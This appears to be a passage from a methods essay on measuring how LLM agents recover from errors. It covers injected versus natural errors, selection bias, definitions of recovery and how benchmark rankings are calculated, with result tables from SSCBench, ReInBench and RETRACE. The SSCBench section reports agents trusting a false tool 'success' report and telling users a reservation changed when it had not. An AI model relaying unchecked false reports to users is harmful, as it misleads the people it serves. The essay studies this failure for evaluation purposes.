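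Reweighting doesn't correct for differences between injected and natural errors of the same type. In the example, it gives 34%, while the true rate is 26%. To estimate this 8-point difference, the experimenter needs a sample of the agent's own silent errors. But a sample large enough to measure the difference precisely is nearly large enough to measure the natural recovery rate directly. Injection therefore saves work only if a difference measured on other agents or tasks also applies to the one being studied, which nobody has shown.

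Reweighting cannot correct for natural errors of a type that the experimenter never injected. Suppose a share $m$ of the agent's errors belongs to such types, and the weighted recovery rate for the rest is $R'$. The true rate could then be anywhere from $(1-m)R'$ to $(1-m)R' + m$. With $m = 0.3$ and $R' = 0.34$, that is 24% to 54%. Kwok and colleagues compared injected and real faults that had no type in common, so the range for them would be 0% to 100%.

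Dividing errors into finer types makes the errors within each type more alike, but it also makes it more likely that some natural types have no injected counterpart, and it usually produces more extreme weights. An experimenter with 100 errors can't match them on type, task difficulty and length of history at once.

### Injecting only into runs that would succeed

Many experimenters inject errors only into tasks that the agent can solve, because a failure is then easier to attribute to the error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests how agents handle false information from tools in simulated shops and airlines. A model attempts the faulty version of a task only after solving the unaltered version.

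Injecting errors only into tasks the agent has solved favours easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent solves 90% of the easy tasks and recovers from 80% of errors on them, but solves only 20% of the hard tasks and recovers from 30% of errors on those. Then 82% of the injected errors will be on easy tasks, and the measured recovery rate will be 71%. If three-quarters of the agent's own errors occur on hard tasks, its recovery rate in ordinary use is about 43%.

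The rule also has a smaller effect in the other direction, because an agent that solves a task once may have been lucky. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini received different marks on about 15% of tasks, even at temperature 0. Some runs with an injected error would therefore have failed without it, but they are still counted as failures to recover.

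Different models are also tested on different cases. For one of the four faults in *SSCBench*, the models qualified for only 18 to 22 of the 30 cases, so He and colleagues repeated their main analyses on the cases that all the models had solved.

### Whether the agent sees that something is wrong

Agents may also have different chances to discover an error. In one *SSCBench* fault, an agent asks the airline's system to change a reservation. The system reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again, and He and colleagues checked that in every case the agent could do so before it had to use the false report.

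They recorded when each agent saw the evidence relative to its first use of the report, such as telling the user that the flight had changed:

| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence afterwards | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| deepseek-flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

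The agents relied on the false report in 101 of the 141 runs. They had already seen the evidence in 17 of these, saw it later in 27, and never saw it in 57. Combining these figures with the table shows that the agents relied on the report in all 84 runs where they hadn't seen the evidence first, but in only 17 of the 57 where they had.

A single failure rate would hide a difference between gpt-5.6-terra and deepseek-v4-pro. Both relied on the false report every time, but deepseek-v4-pro never saw anything that contradicted it. Its results show that it didn't check the report, but not how it would have responded to contradictory evidence.

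Small changes to the interface can greatly affect whether agents check. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back, agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76. An experimenter who leaves out such a cue could measure a much lower recovery rate than users would see.

The effect on a recovery rate is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the probability that the agent sees evidence of an error, $c$ its chance of recovering if it does, and $u$ its chance of recovering otherwise. Then

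$$R = sc + (1-s)u.$$

Suppose an agent recovers from 80% of errors when it sees evidence of them ($c$) and 0% when it doesn't ($u$). If it sees evidence of 90% of injected errors but only 30% of its own, its recovery rates are 72% and 24%, even though it responds to evidence equally well in both cases. An agent may look for evidence less often after its own mistakes, because the confusion that caused a mistake can also make checking seem unnecessary.

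Seeing the evidence isn't always enough. In another fault, a tool returned a booking whose return date was too early to fit the outbound flight shown in the same reply. The agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. With a third fault, which changed the type of payment, they relied on the false value in 89 of 150 runs, although the contradicting evidence again arrived in time in every run. (These comparisons are descriptive, because an agent's own choices determine what it sees.)

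### Different definitions of recovery

He and colleagues recommend separating three outcomes that researchers often call recovery. An agent may avoid relying on a false statement (prevention), stop endorsing it later (revision), or undo its effects (repair). In the reservation experiment, all 27 runs in which the evidence arrived late count as failures of prevention, but 26 count as successful revisions because the agent no longer endorsed the false report by the end. The experiment didn't address whether the agents also repaired the reservation.

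Some definitions of success can make recovery impossible. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a task that changes a calendar counts as correct only if the agent's successful changes are exactly the required ones. Suppose an injected error makes the agent create an event on the wrong date. If the agent deletes that event and creates the right one, the calendar is correct, but the run still fails because of the extra changes.

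Two sets of results from OSWorld illustrate the problem. In ReInBench, Duan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors. With RETRACE, Bang and colleagues measured recovery rates of 27.0% to 6.4% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the number of steps allowed. A reader who compared these numbers might conclude that the newer model is much worse at recovering, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

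| | ReInBench | RETRACE, with no instruction to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Successful and failed | Successful only, and reliable under replay |
| Errors | The agent's own | Deliberate detours by the same model |
| Recovery means | Resolving the error by any route | Returning to the earlier state |
| Time of judgment | Any later step | The end of the recovery attempt |
| Time allowed | The rest of the run | At most 2 to 10 steps |

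Some of these differences probably raise the RETRACE rate, since the detours should be easy to notice and the agent has already solved the task once. But the agent gets little time to recover, which probably lowers the rate. The published totals don't show how much each difference contributes.

Bang and colleagues checked their measure against human judgment. When the screenshot and replay tests disagreed, the combined verdict matched the human one 81.2% of the time. But under the guidelines, annotators judged whether the agent had restored the earlier state, so this agreement supports RETRACE as a measure of restoration, not of whether the agent resolved the error. Researchers could make the two rates more comparable by applying both definitions to the same runs.

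### What paired injection can show

Injecting errors makes it easier to measure how much harm they cause. In ordinary runs, agents make more errors on hard tasks, so runs with errors would fail more often even if the errors did no harm. Injecting errors into randomly chosen runs removes this link between errors and difficulty, as does running every task both with and without the injected error.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* uses the paired method, comparing normal runs with runs in which the agent's first tool call contains a valid but wrong argument, such as Manchester in place of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5).

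The agents failed more than half of the tasks in the clean runs, so the injected error didn't cause most of these failures. The result changed from right to wrong in 286 pairs and from wrong to right in 47. The comparison therefore includes some noise, because the changes from wrong to right must have reasons other than harm from the injected error.

A paired design still needs an accurate measure of success. When three language models judged the same runs by majority vote, the estimated effect was 2.5 points. The judges compared each answer with a description of the task that didn't contain the correct values, and they marked most answers wrong in both conditions. Suppose that, in both conditions, a judge marks wrong answers as wrong with probability $a$ and right answers as wrong with probability $b$. The measured effect is then the true effect multiplied by $a-b$. An effect of 22.0 points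 would shrink to 2.5 if $a-b$ were about 0.11.

Injection also makes it practical to test rare errors. If an agent pays a bill twice in one run out of 1,000, an experimenter needs about 50,000 ordinary runs to collect 50 cases, but only 50 runs if the duplicate payment is injected. The injected runs don't show how often the agent pays twice, but a developer may still want to know whether the agent would correct the error, because the loss could be serious.

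### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

A test can give the wrong recovery rate for every agent and still rank the agents correctly. If injection raises every agent's rate by 20 points, the levels are wrong but the order stays the same. The order can change when agents are good at different things. Suppose agent A is better with loud errors and agent B with silent ones:

| Agent | Loud errors | Silent errors | Overall, 80% loud | Overall, 20% loud |
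|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 72% | 48% |

Agent A ranks first if more than 57% of the errors are loud, and agent B ranks first otherwise. If one agent had a higher recovery rate for both types, it would rank first in any mix, provided both agents faced the same mix. Researchers can therefore check how much a ranking depends on the mix by reporting the recovery rate for each type.

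Differences of this kind may be common. Duan and colleagues looked at OSWorld tasks on which at least one of three agents had recovered from all its errors. Only one agent had done so on 52.9% of these tasks, and all three had on 7.8%. Each agent faced its own errors, so some of the variation comes from differences in the errors and from chance rather than skill.

Differences within a type can also change a ranking. The self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured varied widely in size between models, so moving the same errors from the user's turn to the model's own could change how the models rank.

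The choice of score matters too. These are the results of the wrong-argument experiment for each model:

| Model | Correct without the error | Correct with the error | Drop in points | Share of correct results kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.9% | 10.9% | 36.0 | 23% |
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 42.9% | 34.3 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 57.7% | 24.6% | 33.1 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.3% | 37.7% | 32.6 | 54% |
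| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 41.7% | 24.6 | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.1% | 30.3% | 2.9 | 91% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.1% | 4.6% | 0.6 | 89% |

By the drop in points, o3-mini is the second most fragile model, even though it gave the most correct results both with and without the error. A model that usually succeeds has more to lose. By the share of correct results kept, o3-mini comes fourth. (It completed only 35 pairs, against 175 for each of the others.)

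GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash appear robust on both scores because they seldom had an error to recover from. Gemini-2.0-Flash hardly ever called a tool. GPT-4o-mini executed no call in 95 of its 175 injected runs, and in 79 it made at least one call that the tool rejected as invalid. These models would rank first on a benchmark that rewarded robustness to injected errors, because they failed to use their tools.

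In the 376 pairs where the injected run executed at least one call and the tools rejected none, the share of wrong results rose by 44.7 points. Restricting the analysis to these pairs is meant to leave out runs in which the error had no effect, but the selection depends partly on what the agent did after the injection, so the two conditions may no longer be comparable. A better method would be to let the agent make its first valid call, save the state at that point, and continue from it both with and without the wrong argument.

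Rankings are also unreliable when each agent faces different tasks. Bang and colleagues drew each agent's test cases from its own successful runs. In one OSWorld test set, presentation tasks made up 38% of EvoCUA-32B's cases and 13% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's, while Chrome tasks made up none of EvoCUA-32B's and a quarter of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's. The different mix of tasks may explain part of the difference between their recovery rates.

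### Choosing a design

Which errors an experimenter should use depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable errors | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How often does an agent recover in ordinary use? | All its own errors in a random sample of unaltered runs | Whether annotators missed errors or selected them by outcome |
| Which agent is better at repairing the same damage? | The same restored or injected errors for every agent | Whether the ranking holds for each type of error |
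| Did training improve recovery? | The old agent's errors and the new agent's own | Whether the new agent still makes the old errors |
| How much harm does an error do? | Injected errors, paired with clean runs | Whether the error took effect |
| Can an agent handle a rare but serious error? | Injected errors | Whether the message, the damage and the available evidence are realistic |
| Can an agent fix an error once it knows about it? | Injected or restored errors, with a notice | Whether a fix exists |

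One agent's errors can be easier to fix than another's, so recovery rates measured on each agent's own errors are a poor basis for comparing agents. Training causes the same problem because it changes the errors an agent makes. Testing its effect therefore requires both the errors the agent made before training and those it makes afterward. If the recovery rate rises on the earlier errors but is lower on the new ones, training may have improved recovery while removing the easiest errors.

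Researchers can also combine designs by estimating the mix of errors from a few hundred unaltered runs, testing each common type on restored copies of the agent's own errors, and injecting only the types too rare to collect. If they publish the recovery rate for each type, others can apply the results to their own mix of errors. For example, an agent that recovers from 90% of loud errors and 10% of silent ones would have an overall recovery rate of 50% at a company where half of the errors are silent, and 18% at one where 90% are.
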